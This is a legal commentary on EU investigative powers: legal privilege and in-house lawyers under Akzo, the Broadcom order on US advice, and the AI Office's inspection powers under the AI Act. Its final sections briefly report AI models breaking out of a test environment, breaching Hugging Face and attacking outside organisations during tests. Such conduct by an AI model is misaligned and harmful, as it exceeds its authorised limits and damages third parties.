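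The rules are this strict because the Court of First Instance treats reading a privileged document as a breach in itself. Banning its use as evidence would not be enough, because officials who have read a lawyer's advice know where to look for other evidence, and the company might never find out how they knew.

That works only as long as the envelope stays sealed. In October 2003 the president of the Court of First Instance ordered the court's registry to keep the memo until the judges had ruled. A year later, the president of the Court of Justice overturned that order, the registry returned the envelope, and the Commission read the memo. Three years after that, the judges held that the memo was not privileged, so the companies lost nothing they were entitled to keep. But a ruling in their favour would have come too late to stop the officials from reading it.

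The companies gained nothing from the Commission's two breaches, because the Court found that none of the five documents was privileged and the Commission could keep them all.

#### The hearing officer

A company can also try to settle the dispute before it reaches a court. Since 2011, it has been able to ask the Commission's hearing officer to examine a document it has withheld as privileged, provided it agrees to let the officer see the document. The hearing officer protects the procedural rights of companies under investigation and does not belong to the investigating team. During the *Akzo* case, several lawyers' associations had wanted such an official to receive or examine disputed documents.

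The hearing officer gives both sides a preliminary view without revealing the document's contents, and tries to get them to agree. If they don't, the officer can send a reasoned, non-binding recommendation to the commissioner responsible for competition. This route is still useful to a company with a good claim, because a neutral reader can confirm that the document is what the company says it is, which a description alone can't fully do.

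### Mailboxes and other large sets of data

The procedure comes from cases about a few papers. With the manager's forty thousand messages, the officials already have a copy of everything before anyone has discussed any individual document. They will run searches and read the results on screen, and a search for the name of the withdrawn feature will probably find the law firm's emails. If the company waits to claim privilege until the officials have selected documents, the officials may already have read the advice.

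The company therefore has to raise the issue before the search begins. If it gives the officials the names and email addresses of its outside lawyers, they can set aside messages to or from those lawyers and discuss them separately. Officials won't find a colleague's summary of the advice or a paper written to prepare for a call with the law firm this way if the documents don't name a lawyer. The company has to follow the search closely and object as soon as one of these comes up.

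Attachments need to be checked separately from the email. Noerr's *Revised explanatory note on EC inspections*, which discusses an earlier version of the Commission's guidance, says that officials who select an email store it together with its attachments. A legal opinion may therefore end up in the file because it was attached to an ordinary email about a product launch. A law firm's email can also be protected when the sales figures attached to it are not.

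Officials put unsearched data in sealed envelopes, which are easy to confuse with the envelopes for disputed documents. The unsearched data may include privileged emails that nobody has noticed yet. Noerr advises companies to ask for a copy of the data. A copy would let them look for those emails and prepare their claims before the search resumes.

When the Commission asks for documents in a request for information, the company runs the search and can remove privileged material before it sends anything. Vivendi and Lagardère could do this when the Commission demanded several years of messages from them, according to Freshfields. The Commission also adapted the privilege procedure to protect journalists' sources, letting employees with press cards review the documents and either black out what would identify a source or withdraw the whole document. Because the company reviews the documents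 first, a request for information protects legal advice better than an inspection does, but the Commission has to trust the company's sorting and can question it only afterwards.

### What an abusive claim can cost

A company could delay an investigation by claiming privilege over everything. The Commission raised this risk in *Akzo*, and the Court of First Instance replied that the Commission already had the means to deal with it. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its yearly turnover for making clearly unfounded claims just to gain time, or for refusing a cursory look at a document without an objective reason. It can also treat the conduct as an aggravating circumstance when setting the fine for the infringement itself.

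A failed privilege claim is not necessarily abusive. None of the five documents in *Akzo* was privileged, yet the Court found that the companies had justified their refusal to let officials look at three of them. A claim is more likely to be judged abusive if it covers an entire mailbox just because the manager sometimes wrote to lawyers. The company cannot give a reason for each document, and officials who open a few at random will see that most have nothing to do with legal advice.

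### What legal privilege never covers

Legal privilege protects what client and lawyer say to each other, but not the facts they discuss. If the sales director emails an outside lawyer that she had dinner with two rivals on 4 March, the Commission may not read the email. It may still ask the company when she dined with them, and under *Orkem* the company must answer. Otherwise a company could shield any fact from investigation by mentioning it to a lawyer.

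Sending business records to a lawyer does not make them privileged either. The restaurant bill for the dinner existed for other reasons, so the officials can take the company's copy wherever they find it. If the sales director used the bill and her diary to write a chronology solely for the law firm, the chronology can be privileged, but the bill and the diary are not. The *Akzo* memo shows that even a document about legal problems does not become privileged when it is sent to a lawyer if its author first wrote it for somebody else.

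Whether a document is privileged depends on its author, recipient and purpose, not on a heading such as "privileged and confidential", so a document without the heading can still be privileged. The heading may persuade an official who takes a cursory look to put the document aside. Printing it on every email makes it less useful, because officials who have seen it on routine messages will want better reasons to believe it on a legal opinion.

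## Why advice from in-house lawyers is not protected

An email from an in-house lawyer, meaning one whom the company employs, is not protected, whatever its heading. Suppose the software company's own lawyer wrote to the manager a week before the team withdrew the feature: "The rival will say we did this to hurt them. Please wait until I have looked into it." Commission officials may copy that email and use it to show that the company knew the risk. If the law firm had sent the same email, the officials could not have read it.

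The rule comes from *AM&S*, which protected only advice from lawyers not employed by their client. Companies spent the next three decades asking the EU courts to relax it. The Court of Justice rejected the main attempt in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals & Akcros Chemicals v Commission & Ors* (2010).

### Two emails from Eccles

The papers that officials copied in Eccles in February 2003 included two emails between the general manager of Akcros and a Mr S., who coordinated competition law matters for Akzo. Mr S. was a permanent employee of Akzo's legal department, but few in-house lawyers would have had better guarantees of independence. He belonged to the Netherlands Bar, which supervised him and held him to its code of conduct. Akzo had promised in his contract to respect his freedom to work independently, and Dutch rules provided for impartially settling disagreements between a company and a lawyer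 in his position.

According to the Commission, the first email asked for comments on a draft letter to a third party, and the second only changed some wording. The Commission argued that neither email concerned the rights of defence, so neither would have been privileged whoever had written it. The judges did not examine that argument because they rejected the privilege claim on the lawyer's status alone.

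In November 2009 the Commission fined the companies in a case about heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics, without relying on the emails. It told the Court of Justice that the appeal no longer served any purpose. The Court disagreed because taking a protected document is itself the breach, so the companies had a reason to sue for as long as the Commission kept copies. By then the governments of the United Kingdom, Ireland and the Netherlands had joined the case on the companies' side, and five lawyers' associations had intervened.

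### Whether an employee can be independent

The companies argued that a lawyer's independence comes from professional duties and discipline, which applied to Mr S. as much as to any partner in a law firm. The Court replied that independence requires both those duties and the absence of an employment relationship, a definition that Kokott (2010) had proposed as advocate general in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd and Akcros Chemicals Ltd v European Commission*.

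The Court reasoned that an in-house lawyer depends economically on his employer and cannot ignore its commercial strategy, so he is less able to deal with a conflict between his professional duties and what the employer wants. The Court held that this was true "whatever guarantees he has in the exercise of his profession", so neither the Dutch rules nor the contract could change the outcome. It added that Mr S.'s work as competition law coordinator might affect the company's commercial policy, which tied him even more closely to his employer.

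The Court's rule depends on whether the company employs the lawyer, regardless of how much pressure the lawyer is under, so it is only a rough guide to independence. A small law firm that earns most of its income from one client may find it harder to give unwelcome advice than an in-house lawyer with a secure contract, and the Court did not discuss that comparison. Employment is much easier to check during an inspection, though. An official can usually tell from an email address whether the sender works for the company, but can't tell how much of a law firm's revenue the company provides.

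It is also unclear why less independent advice should be less confidential. If legal privilege exists so that clients will speak openly, managers need it at least as much when they speak to an in-house lawyer. The Court's answer in *AM&S* was that a lawyer collaborates in the administration of justice. On that view, society tolerates secrecy because the client is consulting someone who also serves the law and can refuse to help with a plan. An employee who cannot refuse does not provide that safeguard. The argument is coherent, but it depends on a factual claim about how employed lawyers behave, for which the Court cited no evidence.

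### Equal treatment, national trends and legal certainty

The Court rejected the companies' equal-treatment argument because EU law requires equal treatment only of comparable situations, and it had just found that in-house and outside lawyers are not comparable. Admission to the Dutch bar on the same terms as outside lawyers would not remove an in-house lawyer's economic dependence on the company or "personal identification" with it.

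The companies also argued that national laws had changed since 1982. The Court accepted that protection for in-house advice had become more common by 2004, but it found no uniform tendency or clear majority among the EU's then 27 member states. Many still did not protect such advice, and a considerable number did not admit in-house lawyers to the bar. Although the companies conceded that there was no uniform trend, they failed to persuade the Court that EU law could set a higher standard than some member states did.

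The companies argued that the rights of defence should leave them free to choose their lawyer. The Court answered that a company consulting its in-house lawyer is dealing with an employee rather than an independent third party. It said that anyone who seeks a lawyer's advice has to accept the restrictions that apply to that kind of lawyer, and noted that in-house lawyers also cannot always represent their employer in national courts.

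The weakest part of the judgment is its treatment of legal certainty. The companies objected that the same email might be protected from a national authority but not from the Commission, even though both often apply the same EU prohibition. The Court replied that a company being searched can tell which authority is searching and work out its rights from that. This is true on the day of the inspection, but the in-house lawyer had to decide what to put in writing perhaps three years earlier, when nobody knew which authority, if any, would investigate. The only safe assumption is that the Commission will read everything, and Van Bael & Bellis advise Belgian in-house lawyers to write as if their advice had no protection.

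### The case for changing the rule

Until May 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an exemption from the ban on restrictive agreements. Regulation 1/2003 ended that system and left companies to judge for themselves whether they were complying. Akzo argued that this made in-house lawyers more important, because they know the business and can stop an infringement early. It also argued that compliance programmes need confidential advice to work. The Court replied that the regulation was meant to strengthen the Commission's powers and did not deal with privilege. The Court may have read the regulation correctly, but its reply doesn't address whether companies would assess their own compliance better if written advice from in-house lawyers were confidential.

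Industry and in-house lawyers raised the point again when the Commission reviewed the regulation after twenty years, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New commentary on EU legal professional privilege*. In a November 2025 policy brief that was in effect an answer to them, Kadar and colleagues found no good reason to extend legal privilege to in-house lawyers.

They first argued, as Hausfeld's *Competition Policy Brief* summarises it, that a lawyer's closeness to the business can be useful, but that a subordinate employee may not be able to assess compliance candidly or oppose a doubtful plan. They also thought that in-house privilege was open to abuse and could help companies "conceal or even facilitate wrongdoing", in words that Van Bael & Bellis quote. Finally, they expected it to slow investigations, because in-house lawyers often deal with commercial as well as legal matters, and officials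 would have to check item by item which of their messages were legal advice.

Goodwin's *The In-House Lawyer Question* (2025) criticises the officials for relying on "formal distinctions rather than practical realities". In France, Vogel & Vogel's *Le Policy Brief de la Commission européenne sur le Legal Privilege* (2025) argues that the brief conflicts with both the Court's case law and the needs of compliance.

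One practical argument for change is that smaller companies cannot afford to send every question to a law firm. This applies to a limited group, because a business too small to pay for outside advice is often too small to employ a lawyer. The argument is strongest for a medium-sized company with one or two lawyers who handle everything from leases to competition law. Such a company can pay for outside advice on a merger, but perhaps not on each of the forty distribution contracts it signs in a year. A large company can put a law firm on retainer and copy it into anything sensitive, so the present rule raises its legal costs more than it reduces its confidentiality.

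#### How many countries protect in-house advice

The two sides disagree on how many member states protect advice from in-house lawyers. The officials counted five: Belgium, Ireland, Hungary, the Netherlands and Portugal. Jonathan Goldsmith, a council member of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, puts the figure at around half, or perhaps more. The officials counted only countries where the protection applies in investigations by the national competition authority, so they would have left out a country that protects in-house advice only in civil lawsuits. This may explain most of the gap.

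The officials' way of counting is better suited to deciding what competition inspectors may read. Even Goldsmith's figure is not obviously the clear majority the Court looked for in 2010. The UK, which had some of the most generous rules, has also since left the EU.

The number of countries that protect in-house advice may matter less now that legal privilege also rests on Article 7 of the Charter, which does not depend on such a count. Supporters of in-house privilege could argue that Article 7 protects confidential legal advice from any qualified lawyer. But in *Orde van Vlaamse Balies*, the Court explained this protection by the lawyer's fundamental role in a democratic society, and in *Akzo* it found that employed lawyers are not independent enough for that role.

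#### How companies abuse the protection

Hausfeld, known for bringing damages claims against companies that break competition law, supports the officials and cites US cases as examples. In one, the court found that Google had trained employees to add in-house lawyers to their written communications, and criticised the company for flagrant misuse of privilege. In another, the court found that Amazon had wrongly labelled business documents as legal ones, often after simply copying in a lawyer.

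In Hausfeld's European examples, the in-house lawyers were closely involved in the business, as the court in *Akzo* assumed they would be, and neither company had hidden anything behind a false label. When the Commission investigated the drug maker Teva over its medicine Copaxone, it relied on documents from in-house lawyers who had helped to design the strategy it considered unlawful. In a Spanish case against Merck Sharp & Dohme, handwritten notes by the company's in-house legal director were important evidence. Authorities would have lost useful evidence if the law had protected everything these in-house lawyers wrote.

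The American examples support *Akzo* less than they appear to, because judges discovered the abuse and could deal with it. But someone had to go through the documents to discover it, and the Commission would have to do the same in every large investigation.

The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, told the Law Gazette that a company cannot make a fact secret by telling it to its lawyer. That is correct, and it addresses the fear that companies would use privilege to hide events, but they could still use it to hide their intentions. The Commission may not ask the company to state the purpose of the directors' dinners, so an internal email may be the only proof of it, and that email was quite likely sent to the legal department.

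The officials call the arguments for change unsubstantiated, and nobody seems to have shown that companies comply better where in-house advice is protected. But the officials' prediction that in-house privilege would seriously hamper investigations could also be tested, because the Belgian, Dutch and Irish competition authorities should have noticed such an effect by now. Evidence from those countries would be more useful than examples from American litigation, where the rules on disclosure are very different. Until someone collects it, the law supports the officials' position, but the policy question remains open.

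The EU legislature could change the rule without waiting for the Court, because *AM&S* and *Akzo* interpreted regulations. The pending revision of Regulation 1/2003 could expressly protect some in-house advice, but given the policy brief, the Commission is unlikely to propose this.

### Broadcom's American lawyers

*Akzo* was about a European lawyer and a European inspection. The Commission has since demanded to see advice that in-house lawyers gave in the United States, where the law protects it, as the Supreme Court's 1981 *Upjohn* decision shows.

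In 2023 Broadcom bought VMware, which makes virtualisation software that lets one physical computer do the work of several. Shortly afterwards, European trade groups complained to the Commission about Broadcom's conduct. On 26 February 2026 the Commission ordered Broadcom and VMware's Irish subsidiary to supply information within five weeks. The Commission was investigating whether Broadcom was abusing a dominant position, for example by bundling products, charging abusive prices and making it harder for customers to leave.

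The decision required the companies to hand over every relevant document that EU privilege rules did not cover, even if another jurisdiction's law protected it. On 20 March, Broadcom asked the Commission to treat communications with all outside lawyers as privileged, wherever the lawyers had qualified, and to exclude anything privileged under US law. The Commission agreed to protect communications with outside lawyers but not with in-house lawyers.

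In May, Broadcom and VMware asked the General Court to annul the decision and to suspend it in the meantime. The court granted a temporary suspension while it considered the suspension request. The Commission then formally removed the outside lawyers' advice from its demand, so the dispute over suspension concerned only the in-house lawyers' advice.

In *Broadcom and VMware v Commission*, the president of the General Court refused on 3 August to suspend the decision and lifted the temporary suspension. Broadcom had argued that *AM&S* and *Akzo* did not cover foreign documents that a foreign law protects. According to Macfarlanes, the president answered that the confidentiality of legal communications is a concept of EU law. If foreign laws decided which in-house lawyers were protected, the rule would no longer be uniform. Blake Morgan explains that Broadcom may have expected its lawyers'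 advice to stay confidential under US law, but could hold only the American authorities to that expectation.

The documents' location outside the EU did not help Broadcom either. The Commission was asking a company that does business in Europe for information about conduct that could have substantial effects there, not sending officials to search an office in California. The president reasoned that if documents held outside the EU were out of reach, companies might store their data abroad to frustrate investigations. EU competition law treats a corporate group as a single undertaking, so Broadcom would have had the same obligations if the Commission had written only to the Irish subsidiary.

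Broadcom also called the demand disproportionate. The president replied that the main elements of Broadcom's licensing strategy were the same worldwide, so documents about the EU, or about no particular region, were likely to be relevant. That reasoning seems to leave a company some room to withhold advice that concerns only the United States, by arguing that it is irrelevant to the investigation.

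Goldsmith asks how the court could have decided otherwise. If American in-house lawyers had won, they would have been better protected in Brussels than their European colleagues, and European companies could have avoided *Akzo* by moving their legal departments abroad. This argument is persuasive for advice on EU law. It is less persuasive for advice that American lawyers gave in America on American law, because a company that asks its New York legal department about New York law is not trying to evade EU rules. Broadcom most wants to protect this second kind of advice, and Crofts (2026), in *Broadcom takes fight over protecting US legal advice to top EU court*, describes the appeal as an attempt to keep such advice from the Commission.

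#### What the order decides

The order is interim, so the president had to decide only whether to pause the Commission's demand until the General Court rules on whether the demand was lawful. He expressly did not prejudge that ruling. MLex's *Broadcom's appeal against information request in antitrust probe issued by EU court* (2026) quotes Broadcom's pleas in the main action, in which the company calls the request "a direct and unlawful interference" with privileged communications.

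The order is still a bad sign for Broadcom because the president found that it had no arguable case. An applicant for suspension normally needs only a serious argument whose answer is not obvious, and does not have to show that it will probably win. The judges who hear the main action are free to disagree with the president after full argument.

The Court of Justice received Broadcom's appeal against the order in August, but neither it nor the General Court appears to have ruled since. The Association of Corporate Counsel applied on 13 August to intervene, according to Canadian Lawyer's *ACC applies to intervene in European General Court*.

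### Outside lawyers who qualified abroad

Broadcom's outside lawyers in the United States are independent by any test in *Akzo*, since the company does not employ them. But *AM&S* limited privilege to communications with lawyers entitled to practise in a member state, a limit since widened to the European Economic Area. The Commission therefore considers that advice from an independent New York law firm is not privileged under EU law.

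The Commission let Broadcom withhold that advice out of comity, the courtesy that states and their authorities show to one another's laws. It called this exceptional and limited it to the current stage of the investigation. The concession covered communications containing legal advice and related attachments. Linklaters' *Commission's document reach is global while privilege has limits* points out that comity is a custom rather than a binding rule, so the Commission could decide differently in its next investigation or even later in this one. Linklaters adds that the Commission's practice has varied, and that it has sometimes let companies withhold advice given by both outside and in-house lawyers abroad.

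The EU courts have never had to decide whether the geographical limit on privilege is as firm as the exclusion of in-house lawyers. The need for independence does not explain the limit, because a partner in New York can refuse a client's instructions as easily as a partner in Paris, and also answers to professional rules and a disciplinary body. The limit would make more sense if the Court wanted to be sure that those rules are properly enforced, since it knows how member states regulate lawyers but cannot examine every bar in the world. That concern would justify asking a company to show that a foreign bar enforces its rules, but would hardly justify excluding all foreign bars.

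Van Bael & Bellis also point out that the Court now equates the protection of legal advice under the Charter with that under Article 8 of the Convention, which applies in 46 countries. They say it would be odd if Article 8 protected a Swiss or British law firm's advice in Strasbourg but the same advice had no protection against the Commission.

According to Macfarlanes, the president considered in the *Broadcom* order that exempting the outside lawyers was enough to avoid undermining the rights of defence, the right to a fair trial and private life. If the Commission demands such advice in another case, a company will do better to rely on those rights than to argue that the Commission has no power over documents abroad. Until a court decides the point, it is safer to involve an EU-qualified lawyer when seeking advice on EU competition law.

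### Losing privilege in other countries

A company that hands legal advice over to the Commission may also risk having others demand it. In the United States, a client who voluntarily shows privileged advice to an outsider generally waives the privilege against others as well. Most American appeals courts that have considered the question make no exception for disclosure to a government authority. Customers who sue Broadcom in the United States could therefore argue that it waived the privilege by giving the advice to the Commission.

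A company that answers a simple request risks waiving privilege, because its reply may count as voluntary. Blake Morgan note that the Commission generally adopts decisions under Article 18(3) so that replies do not count as a voluntary waiver under American or British law. A company with sensitive foreign advice should therefore ask for a decision before handing anything over, even if it intends to cooperate.

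In *Broadcom*, the president found that the companies had not shown that disclosing the advice would waive their American privilege, particularly because the Commission was compelling them to disclose it. His finding rested on the evidence before him and cannot bind an American judge, who will apply American law. An American court will probably consider whether the company resisted. Broadcom's challenge to the decision at least created a record that it did not give up the advice willingly. A company that complied without objecting might have more trouble showing this, even though it faced the same fines.

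Even if the American privilege survives, the Commission can use the advice in its own case.

### When national officials inspect

National rules decide what a national authority may read in its own investigation, even when it applies EU competition law. Arthur Cox's *EU competition law investigations* (2025) explains that Irish law protects in-house advice that meets the usual tests for privilege, including in national competition cases. The United Kingdom also protects it. If the British officials at Eccles had been running their own case, they probably could not have read or taken Mr S.'s emails, provided the emails counted as legal advice.

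The national officials in *Akzo* were there to help the Commission, so EU law applied. The Court held that EU law alone determines which documents the Commission may examine and copy. National law governs only the help that national officials give, for example when they overcome a company's resistance. The Court wanted companies to be treated equally wherever the Commission inspects them.

| Who inspects | Rules on legal privilege | Is in-house advice protected? |
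|---|---|---|
| The Commission, with or without help from national officials | EU | No |
| A national authority in its own investigation | National | In some countries |
| A national authority acting at the Commission's request | Probably national | In some countries |

The last row is less certain. Article 22(2) of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission ask a national authority to carry out an inspection for it, and the national officials then use their powers under national law. Akzo relied on this provision to argue that privilege is a national matter. The Court dismissed the argument because the Commission had used its own powers in Eccles. The Court therefore did not have to decide what happens when the Commission delegates an inspection.

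In Belgium, the two sets of rules can produce different results for the same document. Advice from a registered member of the Belgian Institute of Company Lawyers is protected from the Belgian competition authority, but the Commission can read it. It is not clear whether the Commission could then pass the advice to the Belgian authority, which could not have taken it itself. The problem did not arise in *Akzo*, because the Commission told the Court that it had not shared Mr S.'s emails with any national authority.

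France adopted a narrower protection in 2026. French in-house lawyers do not belong to the bar, and the new law protects particular documents rather than the profession. It covers written legal opinions that a qualified in-house lawyer prepares for the company's management and marks as confidential. It does not apply in criminal or tax cases, so a prosecutor could still see an opinion that the French competition authority is not allowed to read.

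The French approach addresses some of the objections in the policy brief. Officials don't have to sort through everything a lawyer wrote, and copying the legal department into an email doesn't protect it. But the approach leaves out most of what in-house lawyers do. The two-sentence warning about the withdrawn feature is not a formal opinion and carries no marking, so it would probably be unprotected under French rules as well as EU rules. Even a correctly marked opinion gives a French company no protection if the Commission carries out the inspection.

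## The inspection powers that EU law now gives over AI developers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the Commission two sets of investigative powers over AI developers, one for general-purpose AI models and one for AI systems. Only one set lets officials enter a company's offices. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of tasks. An AI system is the product people use, such as a chatbot that runs on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic develop both, so the Commission could use either set against them, depending on which duty it thinks they have broken.

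The AI Office enforces both sets of rules. *Article 75a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces a definition under which the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission. A developer therefore faces the same institution that investigated Orkem, Akzo and Broadcom, although different officials carry out the work.

### Written requests and access to models

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) for the documents that the Act requires the company to keep, and for any other information needed to assess its compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its purpose, its deadline and the possible fines. The company's legal representatives or lawyers reply, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

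Unlike competition law, Article 91 does not provide for simple requests that a company may decline. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking a model evaluation "is finable on its own". All Article 91 requests therefore seem to involve the compulsion on which the privilege against self-incrimination depends.

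Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the access the Commission may demand, which includes the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), and the infrastructure that hosts it. Officials may also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model, and they can have as much access as the company's own employees. They can also make the company switch off logs that would record what they did.

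Since August the Commission has been able to order access to AI models by decision and set a deadline. Before that it had to rely on persuasion. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

Neither Article 91 nor the implementing regulation lets officials enter premises or question staff. The nearest thing to a right of entry is the reference to hosting infrastructure, which is weak grounds for visiting a data centre. The regulation lists technical ways to access a model, and the Commission adopted it to set out detailed arrangements for powers the Act already gave it, so it could hardly create a new power to enter buildings.

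The Commission can still find out what staff know, but only indirectly. If it asks in writing why a team gave a model internet access during a test, the company may have to ask the engineers before it can answer. But officials do not question the engineers in person, and lawyers can check the wording of the answer. Staff who want to speak to the Commission directly can use a confidential reporting tool, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes as open to people working with providers of models or systems.

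### Which systems the AI Office can inspect

The power to enter offices comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which added Article 75a to the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. The power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. It also covers systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act.

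The first group has exceptions. National authorities still supervise systems related to products under the EU's product-safety laws, such as medical devices, and systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also supervise some systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. They normally supervise start-ups that build a chatbot on another company's model and businesses that only use someone else's chatbot.

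The AI Office can inspect only to enforce duties that apply to these systems, and few of those duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, officials can check whether a chatbot tells users that it is an AI, or whether a system manipulates people in ways that the Act prohibits. The duties to assess and reduce the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control belong to the rules on the most advanced models, so on the wording of the Act, the Commission cannot enter an office to investigate how a model broke out of a test environment.

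The two regimes overlap in practice because the same engineers may work on the model and the chatbot. Officials who are properly inspecting the chatbot may come across a report about the model's failures. Article 75a(8) limits the use of what they collect to the purposes of "this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, so the Commission could argue that it may use the report in a case about the model. The company could answer that officials may examine only material relevant to the inspection they announced. If inspecting the chatbot was just an excuse to look for papers about the model, the company would have good grounds to challenge the inspection.

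### An inspection under Article 75a

The AI Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it opens a formal investigation, and it must then notify the company. But it may use its powers before opening one, on its own initiative or after a complaint. Article 75a does not expressly require suspicion for an inspection, but the EU courts will probably still expect some, given the reasons the General Court required for a competition inspection in *Michelin*.

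Before the visit, the AI Office must inform the national authority where the company or its legal representative is based, but it does not have to warn the company. The inspection powers in Article 75a come from Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products, which allows unannounced visits. During the visit, the officials must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, the possible fines, and its right to challenge the decision in the Court of Justice.

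The officials then have almost the same powers as under Regulation 1/2003. They may enter the company's business premises, land or property in the EU, examine and copy records, seal premises and records, and ask staff and representatives for oral or written explanations. Competition officials may ask about "facts or documents", whereas the English text of Article 75a has "factors or documents". This is probably a drafting slip, and it would be hard to argue that the legislators meant to give AI inspectors a wider power of questioning, particularly as the questions must still relate to the subject and purpose of the inspection.

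Article 75a has no equivalent of the competition rule that lets officials search private homes with a judge's approval. It also lets officials enter only property in the EU. If a developer does its research in California and has only a sales team in Dublin, officials can visit the Dublin office but not the California one. However, the AI Office may also inspect remotely, and Article 75a does not specify where the data must be. In *Broadcom*, the president of the General Court allowed the Commission to demand documents from outside the EU partly because it was not sending officials there. No court has ruled on whether officials in Brussels may log in to a server in California, which falls somewhere between demanding documents and sending officials.

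If the company resists, the national authority must help the AI Office, with the police if necessary. The AI Office applies for a judge's authorisation where national law requires it, and may apply in advance as a precaution. The judge's review is as limited as in competition cases, but the judge may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach and how serious the suspected breach is.

The AI Office can also ask a national authority to inspect on its behalf, and the national officials use their powers under national law. This again raises the question *Akzo* left open about delegated inspections. In a country that protects in-house lawyers' advice, a developer could argue that national officials may not copy that advice, even though the AI Office probably could.

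Outside inspections, the AI Office can order a company to explain its systems and give access to them. It can also order the company to keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance, which would stop it from routinely deleting its logs while officials decide what to ask for.

### What a refusal costs

The AI Act sets higher maximum fines for obstruction than competition law does. A company that defies an inspection decision risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most breaches of the Act itself carry the same maximum, although fines for prohibited practices can reach 7%. In competition law, the maximum fine for obstruction is a tenth of the maximum for the infringement. An AI developer therefore has less reason to think it could save money by keeping officials out.

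The maximum falls to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for a misleading or incomplete reply to a request about a system. It is unclear which maximum applies when a company answers nine questions but refuses the tenth because it would have to admit a breach. The AI Office could treat the reply as incomplete or say that the company had failed to comply with the decision. If the company's turnover were €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €100 million for an incomplete reply and €300 million for failing to comply.

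| | General-purpose AI models | Systems that the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions to the company | Yes | Yes |
| Technical access | Yes, including code and weights | Yes |
| Entry to offices | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Questions to staff | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| Maximum fine for refusing to comply | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |
| Maximum fine for a misleading reply | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |

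The AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company submit to an inspection or give correct and complete answers during one. These penalties apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, importers, distributors and companies that use AI systems. An engineer who works for one of them is not an operator, so the company pays the penalty if the engineer gives a wrong answer.

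### Where the information may go

Article 75a(8) allows the use of information from these investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act. This limit is weaker than the use limits that protect a person who has to answer, because the AI Office can compel a company to answer and then rely on the answer to fine it under the Act.

The paragraph protects a company more against other authorities. The Commission's competition officials should not be able to base an abuse-of-dominance case on an engineer's answer to the AI Office. For AI systems in large online platforms, recital 32 lets officials use information from an AI Act case to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

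A prosecutor investigating a computer crime should also be unable to use the engineer's answer as evidence. But the paragraph does not settle whether the prosecutor may use the answer as a lead to other evidence, the problem Judge Martens raised in *Saunders*. Article 91 has no equivalent paragraph, so a company that answers questions about a model has to rely on the Act's general confidentiality rules.

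### How the two rights apply

Neither Article 75a nor the implementing regulation mentions the privilege against self-incrimination or legal privilege. The implementing regulation has long provisions on confidential information, but these mainly protect business secrets from other companies. They do not entitle a developer to withhold anything from the Commission.

The courts can still apply both rights, as they did under competition regulations that did not mention them either. The Digital Omnibus makes this easier. Recital 33 requires the AI Office to comply with the Charter whenever it uses these powers, which brings in the case law on lawyers' advice under Article 7 of the Charter. Article 75d requires full respect for the rights of defence in proceedings, which brings in *Orkem* on self-incrimination. The Charter binds the Commission anyway, so both rights should also apply when it investigates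 a model.

Recital 34 adds only the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020. Under that article, an authority must give exact grounds for its measures, tell the company how to challenge them and normally hear the company before acting. These rights help a company contest a decision, but they do not specify which questions it may refuse to answer.

No court has yet applied either right to an AI Act investigation. The *Orkem* rule probably applies, since the Commission is again compelling a company to supply evidence that could be used to fine it. There is also a good case for treating the fines as criminal under the *Engel* criteria. They can be very large, they are meant to deter, and recital 15 of the Digital Omnibus accepts that penalties for some prohibited practices may be criminal in nature.

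The law is less certain for checks that do not follow from any suspicion. *Orkem*, *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* and the other competition cases involved companies that the Commission already suspected. The AI Office can question staff before opening an investigation, and it could describe such a visit as routine product supervision. The Commission might then argue that nobody faces a charge and the company has nothing to admit. A company could reply that *Orkem* protects it from the preliminary stage onwards. The company's argument seems better if the AI Office later uses the answers to impose a fine.

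A developer can claim legal privilege under Article 7 of the Charter for advice from an outside EU-qualified lawyer. Advice from in-house lawyers is likely to be excluded, as in competition cases, because *Akzo* based that exclusion on their lack of independence, which is not specific to cartels. The procedure for disputed documents is less certain, because the AI Act does not provide for the sealed envelope or the hearing officer used in competition cases. The AI Office could adopt the envelope without new legislation, and after *Akzo* it would be wise to do so before its first inspection.

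### From information requests to reported investigations

The Commission has so far used written requests. By 31 July, it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI had disclosed that its models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its model attacked three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office could enforce the rules on models from 2 August. MLex reported that the Commission then sent requests about safety, security and training to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

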